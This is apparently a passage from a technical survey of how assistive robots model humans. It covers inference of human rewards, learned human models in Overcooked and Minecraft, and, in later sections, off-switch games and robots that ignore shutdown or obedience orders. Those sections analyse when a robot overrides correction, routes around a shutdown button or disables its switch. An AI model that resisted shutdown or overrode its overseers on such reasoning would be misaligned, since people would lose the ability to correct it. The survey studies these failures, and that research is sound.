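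Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always return that policy. Observing the human for longer doesn't help, because they already assume that the robot knows the human's policy perfectly.

The robot can't fully protect itself by acting cautiously either. Let rewards run from −1 to 1. If the robot serves tea to someone who rates tea at −1 and coffee at 1, it loses 2, the largest possible loss. If it tosses a coin to choose the drink, it loses at most 1 on average, and no other policy has a smaller worst case. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general theorem by Everitt and others that, whatever the robot does, some reward function makes it lose at least half of the maximum possible loss.

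### Why the simplest explanation is no better

Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring simple explanations doesn't help the learner here, though it usually makes results like this go away. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

For any planner $p$, define an opposite planner by $(-p)(R) = p(-R)$. If the true explanation is the planner $p$ with the reward function $R$, then

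$$(-p)(-R) = p(R),$$

so the opposite planner with the opposite reward function predicts exactly the same behaviour. The program for it needs two extra minus signs at most. Code that picks the lowest value is no longer than code that picks the highest, so simplicity gives the robot no reason to think that she is trying to get what she wants and not what she hates.

Some explanations are very simple but useless. One says that the human gets a reward of 1 for whatever she does and always takes the largest immediate reward. Under this explanation nobody makes mistakes, so a commuter who takes the slow train because she misread the timetable must want to be on the slow train. Writing this explanation down takes little more than a description of the human's policy. No explanation can be much shorter, because running any explanation's planner on its reward function produces the policy, so the explanation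 is itself a description of the policy.

The explanation that people would call reasonable is probably longer than the useless ones, because it has to specify which of her actions are mistakes and how bad they are. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's biases would contain a great many such details. Armstrong and Mindermann offer the claim about length as a conjecture, and it is open to doubt. The shortest program for her policy might compute what she wants and then plan for it, in which case the reasonable explanation would be about as short as the useless ones. Simplicity still wouldn't distinguish it from them, including the explanation with both signs reversed.

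They conclude that the robot needs assumptions it cannot learn from any amount of observation. These "normative assumptions" are about what people want or what counts as rational. People judge one another's wishes and mistakes all the time and often agree, so they must share some assumptions of this kind.

### Two assumptions that break the tie

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the harm a wrong human model can do with the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline because she underestimated how long the work would take. A robot that instead assumes she overvalues the near future might conclude that she enjoys writing late at night, and delete her draft so that she can do it again.

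To avoid choosing a bias in advance, Shah and colleagues let the robot learn the planner. They assume that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks, and they add one of two further assumptions:

- The robot knows what she wanted in some of the tasks.
- She is close to rational, though possibly biased.

Either assumption would settle the case of the tea drinker. Suppose the robot also sees her choose ten dollars over five and assumes that she wants more money. It can infer that she picks the better option when choosing between sums of money, and if she chooses drinks the same way, she prefers tea. Alternatively, the robot can assume that $r$ is high. Neither assumption refutes the impossibility result, since "she wants more money" is itself a claim about what she wants.

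Their robot represents the planner as a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and returns a policy. If the rewards are known, the robot adjusts the network until its policies match the person's. If the network is fixed, the robot adjusts the rewards until the network reproduces what she did.

When the robot knew the rewards in 7,000 small grids, it trained the network on those grids and then inferred the rewards in 1,000 others. When it knew none of the rewards, it first trained the network to imitate a perfect planner, used that network to make a first guess at the rewards, and then adjusted the network and the rewards together on all 8,000 grids. The initial training on a perfect planner steers this second method away from the opposite explanation. When Shah and colleagues removed that step, the inferred rewards were almost useless.

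They tested both methods on twelve simulated people. One was rational, two were impatient (one foresaw her own temptations and one didn't), one was short-sighted, and two misjudged the risk of slipping. The other six were the same people with Boltzmann noise added. The score is the reward that a perfect planner would earn by following the inferred rewards, as a percentage of the maximum. The table gives average scores separately for people with and without noise.

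| Robot's planner | People without noise | People with noise | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes a rational human | 87% | 47% | 67% |
| Network that assumes a Boltzmann human | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| Network learned from tasks with known rewards | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Network learned from a rational starting point | 87% | 86% | 86% |
| Exact planner, nothing learned | 96% | 48% | 72% |

Learning the human model works about as well as the better of the two fixed assumptions, so it helps a designer who doesn't know which is better. The gain was largest for noisy, impatient people. When the rewards were known, the learned planner scored about 99% with these people, compared with about 76% for the network that assumed a Boltzmann human.

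Shah and colleagues are nevertheless pessimistic. They write that the loss from using a neural network as a planner is much larger than the benefit of learning. They cite the results for a rational person, where an exact planning algorithm scored 98.1% and the two learned networks scored 86.9% and 88.5%. The full results are more favorable to learning. The exact planner beats the learned networks with nearly everyone who isn't noisy, even people whose biases it ignores, but with noisy people it scores only about half as high as the networks. An exact planner that expects noise would be a fairer comparison, but they don't report one.

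A bigger obstacle to using the method is the data. The robot saw complete policies for 8,000 grids, and nobody will demonstrate that much.

In most later work, the designer picks the kind of bias and the data determine its strength. Ghosal and colleagues did this for noise when they fitted β to tasks with known rewards. A bias that the robot knows about can even help it. In one example from *Human irrationality*, a rational person moves away from a dangerous hole whatever θ is, while an optimist risks the hole to head for the larger of two rewards, so the robot learns which one is larger.

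### Better predictions and worse inferences

Designers usually judge a learned human model by how well it predicts actions, but as noted earlier, the better predictor can be worse at inferring θ. The proof by Milli and Dragan uses a data set of nine items. In their version the items are symbols, but they could be nine mornings in a kitchen:

| | Opens the tea tin | Fills the kettle | Grinds coffee beans |
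|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted tea (3 mornings) | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Wanted coffee (6 mornings) | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Both human models they compare are exactly right about people who want tea. For people who want coffee, the first model gives filling the kettle a probability of 1/3 and grinding beans 2/3, which matches how often each happened. The second model reverses these probabilities.

The predictive likelihood is the probability that a model gives to all nine actions when it knows what the person wanted each time. For the two models it is

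$$\left(\tfrac23\right)^6\left(\tfrac13\right)^3 \quad\text{and}\quad \left(\tfrac23\right)^4\left(\tfrac13\right)^5,$$

so the first model predicts four times better.

The inferential likelihood is the probability that a robot using the model gives to the true drink on all nine mornings, when it sees only the actions and starts with even odds. The tea tin and the coffee beans give the drink away under both models, so only the three mornings with the kettle matter. The first model says that tea drinkers and coffee drinkers are equally likely to fill the kettle, so the robot gives the truth a probability of 1/2 each time. Under the second model, coffee drinkers are twice as likely to fill it, so the robot gives coffee 2/3 and tea 1/3. Two of the three people wanted coffee. The results are

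$$\left(\tfrac12\right)^3 = \tfrac18 = 0.125 \quad\text{and}\quad \tfrac13\left(\tfrac23\right)^2 = \tfrac{4}{27} \approx 0.148.$$

The worse predictor is therefore better at inference. (Milli and Dragan print the last exponent as 3, which would give 8/81, or about 0.099, and contradict their claim. Their own data give 2.)

The second model scores higher only because the robot has a bad prior. If the robot knew that coffee is twice as common, the first model would score 4/27, or about 0.148, and the second 16/125, or 0.128.

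Shah and colleagues report a more extreme case that doesn't depend on the prior. They also measured how well each method predicted a person's moves after the walls were rearranged. For the rational person, the best predictor was a network trained jointly with the rewards and without the rational starting point. It predicted 72.4% of her moves correctly, but the rewards it inferred earned 2.6% of the maximum. The exact planner predicted 25.7% of her moves correctly, and its inferred rewards earned 98.1%.

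The network and the rewards had probably adapted to each other in a way that made the rewards misleading to other planners. If the network learns that she moves toward low numbers, it can predict her perfectly well from a reward map with the signs reversed, but any other planner that follows the map will go the wrong way. This is the opposite explanation again, and training for prediction does not prevent it. The exact planner's low score is partly harmless, since several moves are often equally good and a robot can infer what she wants without being able to predict which of them she will pick.

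Milli and Dragan suggest fitting the human model directly for inference. They note that this is harder, because Bayes' rule divides by a sum over all possible values of θ, and that sum changes whenever the model does. The sum has eight terms on their coloured grid, but it would have more than $10^{400}$ in the Minecraft game of Laidlaw and colleagues.

### Learning a partner from recorded games

If a robot already knows the goal and only has to work well with a person, it needs a human model mainly to predict what that person will do. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) studies this simpler problem in a version of the video game Overcooked, where two cooks put onions in pots, wait for the soup and deliver it. Both players know that soup earns points, so there is no θ to infer.

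At the time, the standard way to train a strong game-playing program was self-play, in which the program practises against copies of itself. Expecting a perfect opponent is fairly safe in a competitive game, because the opponent's mistakes can only help the program, but in a cooperative game a partner's mistakes hurt both players. Carroll and colleagues give an example in which the program aims for a joint outcome worth 8, its partner makes the wrong move, and they both get 1.

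They recorded pairs of people playing in five kitchens, with about 16 recordings for each kitchen, and trained a human model by behaviour cloning, which means training a network to predict a person's next action from the current state without modelling what she wants. They then trained a program to earn as many points as possible with the cloned human as its partner. They tested the program with a second clone, made from the half of the recordings they had held back, and then with 60 people recruited online.

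When paired with the second clone, the programs trained by self-play did far worse than when paired with themselves, and the program trained with the first clone did much better. With people, the differences were in the same direction but smaller. The program trained with the first clone earned significantly more points overall than the two kinds of program trained without human data. It did better than they did in three kitchens and about as well as the best of them in the other two.

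In one kitchen, the self-play program used only the top pot and waited for soup from it while its human partner filled the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, it kept walking in one direction and bumping into people until they gave way. The program trained with the clone used both pots, and when it carried onions it tended to adapt to the route the person had chosen.

Cloning also has weaknesses. The cloned cooks sometimes got stuck, for example by walking into each other indefinitely, so Carroll and colleagues made them take a random action after three steps in the same place. In the two kitchens that required the most planning, the clones were poor models of people, and the program's advantage shrank. The clones also never learn, whereas real people worked out the habits of the self-play programs during a game and adjusted to them. This may be why those programs did better with people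 than with the clones.

A bad clone can do more harm to a program that plans exactly than to one that learns by trial and error. Carroll and colleagues gave a planning algorithm the first clone as its human model and paired the algorithm with the second clone. It got stuck in loops and could do much worse than a planner that had no human data. The same algorithm did well when it had an exact model of its partner.

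Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their main result could have another explanation. A clone behaves more erratically than a self-play partner, so the program may have benefited from the variety and not from the resemblance to people. They thought this unlikely, but later results suggest that variety can help a lot. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) tested a program trained to handle many different conventions, such as which way to walk round a ring-shaped kitchen. In that kitchen, people scored more with the program than the average for people playing with an expert human partner, though the difference was only just significant (p = 0.045).

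If people also differ in what they want, practice partners who differ only in their conventions aren't enough. In an example from *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023), a person who dislikes onions starts making tomato soup. A program that had practised with many partners who all aimed for the highest score ignored her tomatoes, added onions and produced a worthless mixture. The paper therefore recommends practice partners whose preferences differ from the game's official reward. The person's preferences are then a hidden θ again, and the robot needs to know how behaviour depends on θ.

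### Building a house from a hidden plan

In Laidlaw and colleagues' Minecraft game, the hidden θ is the plan of a house. The game uses a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells, each empty or holding one of nine types of block. The person sees the plan as a transparent blueprint over the building site. Each correct placement or removal of a block adds 1 to the reward, and each wrong one subtracts 1. The houses come from a data set in which people built whatever they liked, and the researchers kept some of the houses for testing.

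The first attempt used PPO, a standard algorithm that learns by trial and error, to train an assistant for a cloned human model. The assistant learned to do almost nothing. Early in training it can't yet infer the plan, so most of the blocks it places are wrong and lose points. It learns to avoid building before it can learn what to build. The reward also depends on what the human does, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the assistant's own actions.

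Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks and giving it an extra incentive to place correct ones helped slightly. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that the first change could be dangerous, because an assistant rewarded only for its own blocks may gain by keeping the person from working.

AssistanceZero, their algorithm, separates inferring the plan from acting on it. From the history of the game, a neural network predicts the probability of each block type in each cell of the finished house, the probability of each action the human might take next, and the reward still to come. It also makes a first suggestion for the assistant's action. Before acting, the assistant simulates many ways the game could continue. In each one, it picks an action for itself, draws a human action from the predicted probabilities, and scores the outcome by averaging the reward over the predicted probabilities for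 the finished house. It then favours the action it explored most.

This also avoids the enormous sum in Bayes' rule, because the network doesn't compute a likelihood for each possible house. It plays many games with the simulated human, is given the true plan for each, and adjusts its predictions to give the true blocks a higher probability. The assistant is therefore trained directly for inference, as Milli and Dragan suggested, but the accuracy of the simulated human still limits what it learns.

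The table shows averages over 1,000 games with the cloned human on new houses. The last column is the number of the assistant's correct blocks minus the number of its wrong ones.

| Partner of the cloned human | House completed | Actions by the human | Built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 70.8% | 200 | |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO with both changes | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

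AssistanceZero did just as well when it skipped the imagined games at test time and used the network's first suggestion, so its advantage comes from training rather than from the extra computation. But a version whose network had no memory of earlier steps contributed nothing, as one would expect of a robot that can't accumulate evidence about θ.

### Which human model made the best assistant?

Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight human models. Two were trained from reward alone to build a known house quickly, one of them with some randomness to approximate a Boltzmann human. Three were clones, trained on games people played alone, games they played with a human assistant, or both. The data were only 18 games by five people. The last three combined each clone with planning, using a method called piKL, which looks ahead for actions that earn more reward but starts from those the clone predicts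 are likely.

The next table compares four of them with real people playing alone. Cross-entropy measures how badly a model predicts people's actions, so lower is better.

| Human model | Cross-entropy | House built after 5 min | after 10 min | after 20 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only, with randomness (PPO) | 12.23 | 96% | 99% | 100% |
| Reward only (AlphaZero) | 6.85 | 97% | 100% | 100% |
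| Clone, all games | 1.89 | 17% | 41% | 71% |
| Clone with planning, all games | 1.98 | 44% | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | | 42% | 80% | 95% |

If the logarithms are natural, a cross-entropy of 1.89 means the clone typically assigned a probability of about 15% to the action a person took, while the first model in the table assigned about one in 200,000.

The clone predicts single actions best, so a designer who looked only at prediction would pick it, but it builds far too slowly. Its small errors add up, because each one can take it into a situation that none of the five people had been in, where it has nothing to imitate. Planning corrects this but makes prediction slightly worse. Laidlaw and colleagues could adjust how closely the planner followed the clone, and they chose a setting that matched people's speed. When the planner followed the clone more closely than that, it predicted better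 but built too slowly, and when it followed less closely, it built too fast and predicted worse.

The combined models seemed to produce the best assistants. The reward-only models produced the worst, which Laidlaw and colleagues take as evidence against modelling people as rational or Boltzmann. The result is good evidence against doing so without fitting the model to data. But both reward-only models build nearly the whole house in the time real people take to build less than half, so their noise level was clearly not matched to people. A Boltzmann model with a fitted β might have done better.

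The clones also predicted better when they had a memory of earlier actions, although an optimal human in a CIRL game doesn't need memory. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that a model with memory can represent a mixture of people with different skills, because a player's first moves indicate her skills.

The next comparison was with two assistants trained more like today's commercial ones. The first learned to predict the next human action without seeing the plan, much as a coding tool completes a line, and acted only when it was confident. The second started from the same network and then learned to imitate an expert human assistant. The simulated human needed 245 actions when building alone, only four or five fewer with either of these assistants, and 179 with AssistanceZero. AssistanceZero had an advantage because all of these tests used the human model it had trained on.

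### Sixteen people and one human model

The study with people removes that advantage. Sixteen participants each built one house five times, first alone for practice and then once in each of four conditions: alone, with the assistant that imitated an expert, with AssistanceZero, and with an expert human. The researchers balanced the order of the conditions across participants, since people get faster at a house they have built before. They didn't tell participants which assistant they had, or even that the assistants differed.

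Participants were particularly impressed by how AssistanceZero responded to corrections. If it had built a wall too high and the person broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

This is the best evidence so far that a robot can use a learned human model with people it has never met. Five people's games were enough to train an assistant that helped sixteen others build houses that neither it nor its human model had seen in training. But the participants tested only one assistant trained by AssistanceZero, with one human model. The only evidence on whether people would also have preferred it to an assistant trained on a plain clone or a well-fitted Boltzmann human comes from the simulations.

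The method avoids the impossibility result because the researchers told each of the five people which house to build. Every recorded action therefore came with its true θ, and the model could learn how behaviour depends on the goal. This is the assumption of known rewards from Shah and colleagues. It is easy to satisfy with blueprints, but much harder with the things people want from an assistant in daily life, because nobody has written those down.

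### Language models as simulated users

Language models offer a cheap substitute for such recordings. In the chatbot training proposal described earlier, Laidlaw and colleagues use a language model to simulate the user, perhaps after further training it on real chats. The prompt specifies θ, so the designer can generate as many conversations with a known goal as the budget allows. For a coding assistant, θ could be a set of tests that the finished program must pass, with some hidden from the simulated user. The assistant would then have a reason to look for bugs that the user would never notice.

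The 2026 work on clarifying questions described earlier uses a language model to play the user and puts the user's intent in the prompt. This gives a designer pairs of goals and actions, as in the Minecraft recordings, but the actions aren't a person's. A language model that has read its task description will probably state the task more completely and consistently than someone who is still working out what she wants. An assistant trained with it might then take silence about a detail as evidence that the detail doesn't matter, just as the pedagogic robot on the pavement treats the absence of a signal as proof.

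Checking whether a simulated user's messages sound realistic is therefore a weak test, for the same reason that predictive likelihood is a weak test of a human model. A better test would be to give real people and the language model the same set of tasks and compare how their messages change from one task to another, because an assistant infers the task from those differences.

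## Can a wrong human model make the robot ignore correction?

The robot uses its human model to interpret an order to stop, as it does with any other human action. If the model assigns a high probability to mistaken orders, the robot may conclude that the person reaching for the off switch is wrong about what is good for her. Whether it lets her press the switch then depends on how sure it is of its own judgment.

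### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduces the problem to one decision. A robot is considering an action worth $U$ to the human. She knows $U$, but the robot has only a belief about it. The robot can act at once, which bypasses her and earns $U$, or switch itself off, which earns 0. It can also announce the action and wait for her to either allow it or switch the robot off.

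Let $\pi(U)$ be the probability that she allows an action worth $U$. Compared with the better of the other two options, waiting gains the robot

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\, 0\}.$$

A rational human allows the action unless $U$ is negative, so the first term becomes $\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]$, which is never smaller than the second. Waiting for her is therefore never worse, however confident the robot is. It is strictly better if the robot thinks $U$ could be either positive or negative, because she will stop the action only when it would harm her.

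This works because her decision depends on $U$. If she pressed the switch at random, allowing the action with a fixed probability $p$, waiting would earn $p\,\mathbb{E}[U]$, which is never more than the better of the other two options. Her decision is also useless to a robot already certain of $U$, so that robot has no reason to wait for anyone who might make a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car knows what it should do, and the toddler is a poor judge of when to stop it.

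If the robot's belief about $U$ is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from waiting is

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\,P(\text{she overrules the robot}).$$

The slope $\pi'(U)$ measures how much more often she allows an action as it gets better. The first term is large if the robot is unsure and she is discerning. The second term is what the robot would lose if she overruled it at random.

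A designer could make the robot defer more by giving it more doubt than the evidence justifies, but this would make it less useful. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot got the most reward when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and inducing it to wait reduced its reward more when it had more actions to choose from. They also note that the human is the robot's only source of information in this game. If there were another source, the robot might disable the switch, learn what it needed and then decide for itself. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats the absence of another source as a third condition for deference, alongside well-calibrated uncertainty and a sufficiently rational human.

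### A human who is sometimes wrong

Suppose the action is worth +1 with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4, so acting at once earns 0.2 on average. The human makes the wrong decision with probability $e$, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting for her earns

$$0.6\,(1-e) - 0.4\,e = 0.6 - e,$$

so the robot should wait if $e$ is below 0.4. A wrong estimate of $e$ can change what it does.

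| Her real error rate | Robot's estimate | What the robot does | What it earns | What it could have earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | waits | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.45 | acts at once | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 0.45 | 0.1 | waits | 0.15 | 0.20 |

The threshold of 0.4 is the robot's own chance of being wrong if it acts. When gains and losses are equal in size, the robot waits whenever it thinks the human is less likely to be wrong than it is. A robot that is 99% sure that its action is right waits only for someone who errs less than 1% of the time. Overconfidence about the action therefore has the same effect as underestimating the human's reliability.

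In this example, it is safer for the robot to overrate the human than to underrate her. If she does at least as well as a coin toss, the robot loses at most 0.1 by wrongly waiting but can lose 0.4 by wrongly acting. If the action is good 90% of the time, however, the two losses swap, so the example doesn't justify a rule that robots should always wait.

Whether a robot should wait for a human's decision depends on which mistakes she makes as well as how often she makes them. Suppose an action earns 1 with probability 0.95 and loses 10 with probability 0.05, for an average of 0.45. A Boltzmann human with β = 0.4 makes the wrong decision 40% of the time when 1 is at stake, but only 1.8% of the time when 10 is. Waiting for her decision earns 0.56 on average. A robot that assumes a 40% error rate whatever the stakes expects only 0.37 from waiting, so it acts without waiting.

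Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, use error rates of this simpler kind. They let the rate differ between good and bad actions, which is enough for this example, but not between slightly bad and disastrous ones. Their claim to cover every kind of irrationality is therefore too strong. (Their shortcut for comparing acting with waiting also drops a term. As printed, it would never favour acting at once.)

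Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, object that this model represents an irrational human as someone who tries to get the worst outcome, and that its robot never learns what she likes. In their version, the human first compares pairs of risotto recipes with different amounts of butter. The closer two recipes are in her preferences, the more often she confuses them. The robot uses her answers to estimate her taste, then decides whether to cook a new recipe or ask first. They again find that deference makes sense only if the robot is uncertain about her preferences. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) returns to simple probabilities, one for which action the human prefers and one for whether she is rational, and maps the combinations for which the robot defers.

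### False alarms and missing information

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that a shutdown request should increase an artificial agent's credence in rare, catastrophic outcomes. The size of the increase depends on how often the agent thinks people raise false alarms.

Suppose a robot's plan has a reward of 1 but also a one-in-a-thousand chance of a catastrophe with a reward of -100. The robot expects the human to request a shutdown 90% of the time if a catastrophe is coming. If it thinks she raises a false alarm 1% of the time, her request increases the probability of catastrophe to about 8%, and the robot should shut down. If it thinks her false-alarm rate is 20%, her request increases the probability only to about 0.4%. The robot then expects a reward of about 0.55 from continuing, so it ignores her.

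Some proofs exclude this case by assumption. *Human Control* (2023) proves that a CIRL robot respects shutdown requests under four conditions, including that the human never asks for a shutdown when she would be better off without it. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) proposes giving shutdown commands strict priority, so that no expected benefit can outweigh them. It assumes that human error affects only the lower-ranked preferences, on the grounds that preferences about shutdown are simple enough for people to get right. Strict priority would keep a robot from ignoring a user it underrates, but it would also make the car obey the toddler's shutdown commands.

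Even a perfectly rational human can make the wrong decision if she lacks information. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) proves that a robot may then have a reason to disable its switch. If she stops a good action because she can't see a fact that the robot can, her decision is reasonable given what she knows, but it looks just like an error to the robot. The robot always defers to a human who knows more than it does and never to one who knows less. Telling the human more, or the robot less, can even make the robot less willing to defer.

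### Obedience and value

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a human who gives an order at every step and a robot that decides whether to follow it. The robot's obedience is how often it follows her orders, and its "autonomy advantage" is how much more reward it earns than a robot that always obeys.

The two measures conflict, since a robot can earn more than an obedient one only by sometimes disobeying. With a correct model of the human, the best robot acts on the mean of its belief about θ. On average it does at least as well as a blindly obedient robot, because it could always choose to obey. It obeys every order only if the human is rational. If she is noisy, it obeys less as it learns more, until it follows only the orders that are best for her. The noisier she is, the more the robot can eventually gain by disobeying, but the longer it takes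 to learn θ from her orders.

A wrong model can turn the advantage into a loss. Milli and colleagues compare the best robot with a maximum-likelihood robot, which ignores the prior and acts on the θ that makes her past orders most probable. Misjudging the β of a Boltzmann human doesn't change the maximum-likelihood robot's actions. The Boltzmann formula depends only on the product of β and the rewards, and the rewards here are linear in θ. A robot that assumes twice the true β therefore halves its estimate of θ, which leaves the best action the same.

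The best robot lacks this protection because β determines how much weight it gives the human's orders relative to the prior. In the earlier example with two goals, the human's five actions multiplied the odds of goal A by 2.7 if β was 1 and by 148 if it was 5. If the prior odds are 4 to 1 for goal B, then B is still more probable when β is 1, but A is far more probable when β is 5. The maximum-likelihood robot picks A in both cases, which is the wrong choice if β really is 1 and the prior is right.

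The protection also requires that θ can be any size. In the office-supplies game, θ must be between 0 and 1, so the robot can't rescale its estimate of θ. That is why underestimating β misled it about the person with θ = 0.45.

Milli and colleagues also prefer the maximum-likelihood robot because it gives people the benefit of the doubt early on. It follows the first order it receives as long as some θ would make that order the best one (they cap the size of θ, since otherwise a larger θ would always fit a single order better). It also follows the first order whenever a robot acting on some other estimate of θ would. The best robot may refuse even a sensible first order if its prior counts against that order.

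Missing features are more dangerous than a wrong β. Suppose a delivery robot knows only about time and cost and can choose between three routes: one fast and cheap, one slow and expensive, and one exactly halfway between. The human orders the middle route because it is quiet. No weighting of time and cost makes that route the single best choice, so the robot treats her order as a mistake and never follows it. In simulations with ten actions and ten features, robots that lacked some of the features obeyed less than they should have and could do worse than a blindly obedient robot. Robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary but still learned to outperform a blindly obedient one.

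To test for missing features, the robot obeys the first ten orders and checks how many it would have followed if each had been its only evidence. A maximum-likelihood robot with the right features should have followed almost all of them. If the robot would have followed fewer, it probably lacks a feature, so it obeys from then on. In the simulations, this robot earned more reward than the ordinary maximum-likelihood robot when features were missing and did just as well when none were.

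### A robot with a sign error

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, points out that a test like this runs on the same faulty robot. Suppose a programming error makes the robot treat two actions as one, and whenever it chooses this action it performs the worse of the two. The human always orders the better one. The robot predicts her orders perfectly and passes the test, but it never carries them out, even if the better action is shutting down.

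His main example is a sign error. The robot can take a risky action worth $2 - 52\theta$ to the human, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, or a safe one that is always worth 1. In one robot out of ten, the programmers have typed a plus instead of a minus, so the robot values the risky action at $2 + 52\theta$. It takes this action whatever the human says, because 2 and 54 are both more than 1. In 5% of games the sign is wrong and θ is 1, and she loses 50. These losses average 2.5 per game over all games, and she never gains more than 2 in any game, so her average result is negative whatever she does, and she would be better off without the robot.

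Adding a shutdown button partway along the risky path doesn't help. Shutting down is worth 0, and the faulty robot estimates that continuing is worth 2 or 54, so it treats an order to shut down as a human mistake.

Carey then hard-codes the robot to obey the button. The human can now order the safe action first and a shutdown second. Working robots follow the first order and earn 1, while faulty ones ignore it and the second order stops them, for an average of 0.9. But if a faulty robot can reach its goal by a path that avoids the button, it takes that path. Rewarding shutdown heavily makes the working robots shut down too. A reward exactly equal to what the robot expects to lose by shutting down removes its reason to resist, but then any small benefit from avoiding the button, such as reusing the button's parts, makes it take the detour.

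*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) describes Carey's result as a case in which the robot's uncertainty about the reward function is "not appropriately specified". On this view, the fault lies in the prior, because the robot gives no probability to the true reward function. The numbers in the example support this. Suppose the faulty robot gives a probability δ to its sign being wrong and assumes that the human gives the wrong order one time in 200. It is on the risky path when she orders a shutdown, and it has learned nothing else about θ. It obeys if

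$$\delta\,(0.995 \times 50 - 0.005 \times 2) > (1-\delta)\times 0.005 \times (2 + 54),$$

which is true if δ is above about 0.6%. The left side is what the robot expects to save by shutting down if the sign is wrong, and the right side is what it expects to give up if the sign is right and her order was a mistake.

A little doubt about the sign would therefore have been enough. But if the robot assumes that one order in five is a mistake, it needs a δ of at least 22%. Carey's robot has a reasonable human model but a wrong reward function. A worse human model would make that reward function much harder to correct.

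Carey answers that the robot would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, which is computationally hopeless, and that real systems will rely on shortcuts with errors of their own. A programmer who thought of the sign error would fix it. A shutdown button is for errors that nobody foresaw, so he wants a small, separately verified module that can override the robot, and a robot that has no reason to remove it. The reply that the prior was at fault is right about his example, but it does not protect against a mistake that the designer never considered.

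### Doubt that runs out

Even a good prior may not keep the robot correctable, because the robot defers out of uncertainty about what the human wants, and learning reduces that uncertainty. Critics call this the problem of fully updated deference. A comment on the forum post *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* gives the example of a robot that becomes convinced that someone loves vanilla ice cream. When she begs for chocolate, the robot may decide that she is biased against admitting how plain her tastes are.

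The post *Updated deference is not a strong argument* argues that this doesn't refute the approach, because if the robot has learned her preferences correctly, there is nothing left to correct. That is true, but the ice cream robot is just as certain and is wrong. A commenter on the post replies that uncertainty about θ doesn't avoid the basic difficulty of modelling human error, and Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility result supports this. Another commenter suggests letting a system learn human preferences and inspecting what it has learned before giving it to a powerful agent. This would at least let people find the vanilla mistake while the robot is still too weak to act on it.

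### Steering the robot and stopping it

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac attribute the problem to how the literal robot interprets actions. They call this robot "short-term incorrigible" in their block game because, if the prior for goal A is below 1/3, it builds B whatever the human does. The human can redirect the pedagogic robot in one step from any prior.

The person who wants A needs no special skill for this, since a literal human would make the same side move. But people who want B have to be careful, because the side move is a reliable signal for A only if they avoid it. They have little reason to, since avoiding it gains them only 0.017 blocks on average, given a prior of 0.01 and the noise that the algorithm assumes in the imagined literal robot. For the pedagogic robot to consider A more likely than B after a side move, it has to assume a human with a β of about 270, who notices a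 difference that small and acts on it 99% of the time. If real people who want B are less careful, many of them will redirect the robot by accident.

The literal robot is impossible to redirect partly because the game ends with its move. Suppose it had to announce its block first and would place nothing if she vetoed it. With a prior of 0.2, it gives A a probability of 1/3 after her side move and plans to put its block on top. It should wait for her approval, by the rule from the off-switch game, if it thinks she errs less than a third of the time. She still can't get A this way, but she can stop the robot from spoiling it. A veto is also easier for her than a signal, because she only has to recognise a wrong block, not imagine what the robot will infer from her move.

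The pedagogic robot has less reason than the literal robot to offer a veto. If it assumes a perfectly rational teacher, it is certain of her goal after one move, so it expects no benefit from asking and would skip the question to avoid even a slight delay. This makes it harder to stop than the literal robot, although it is easier to steer. A literal human who wanted B but played the side move by chance would need to stop it.

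The pedagogic robot is more willing to wait if it expects a little noise. With the same prior and a $\beta^H$ of 5, it gives A a probability of 71% after a side move, so she can still steer it towards A. That leaves a 29% chance that it has misunderstood her. Since it expects someone with that $\beta^H$ to misjudge a single block less than 1% of the time, it should ask her before it builds.

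## How should a robot act when it does not know its partner's type?

A robot that doesn't know whether its partner is literal or pedagogic can treat her type as one more unknown and infer it. It can also check whether any of its models fits her, prepare for many kinds of partner at once, or learn from results without a model of her. A designer can change the interaction so that her type matters less.

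### Inferring the type along with the goal

The most direct method is a joint belief, which gives a probability to every combination of θ and a type $k$. Bayes' rule updates them together:

$$b_{\text{new}}(\theta, k) \;\propto\; P(a^H \mid s, \theta, k)\; b_{\text{old}}(\theta, k).$$

In the choice between grass and pavement, let the robot start with even odds on both questions. It then sees her take the pavement.

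| | Prior | Chance that she takes the pavement | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grass is fine, literal human | 0.25 | 1/2 | 0.2 |
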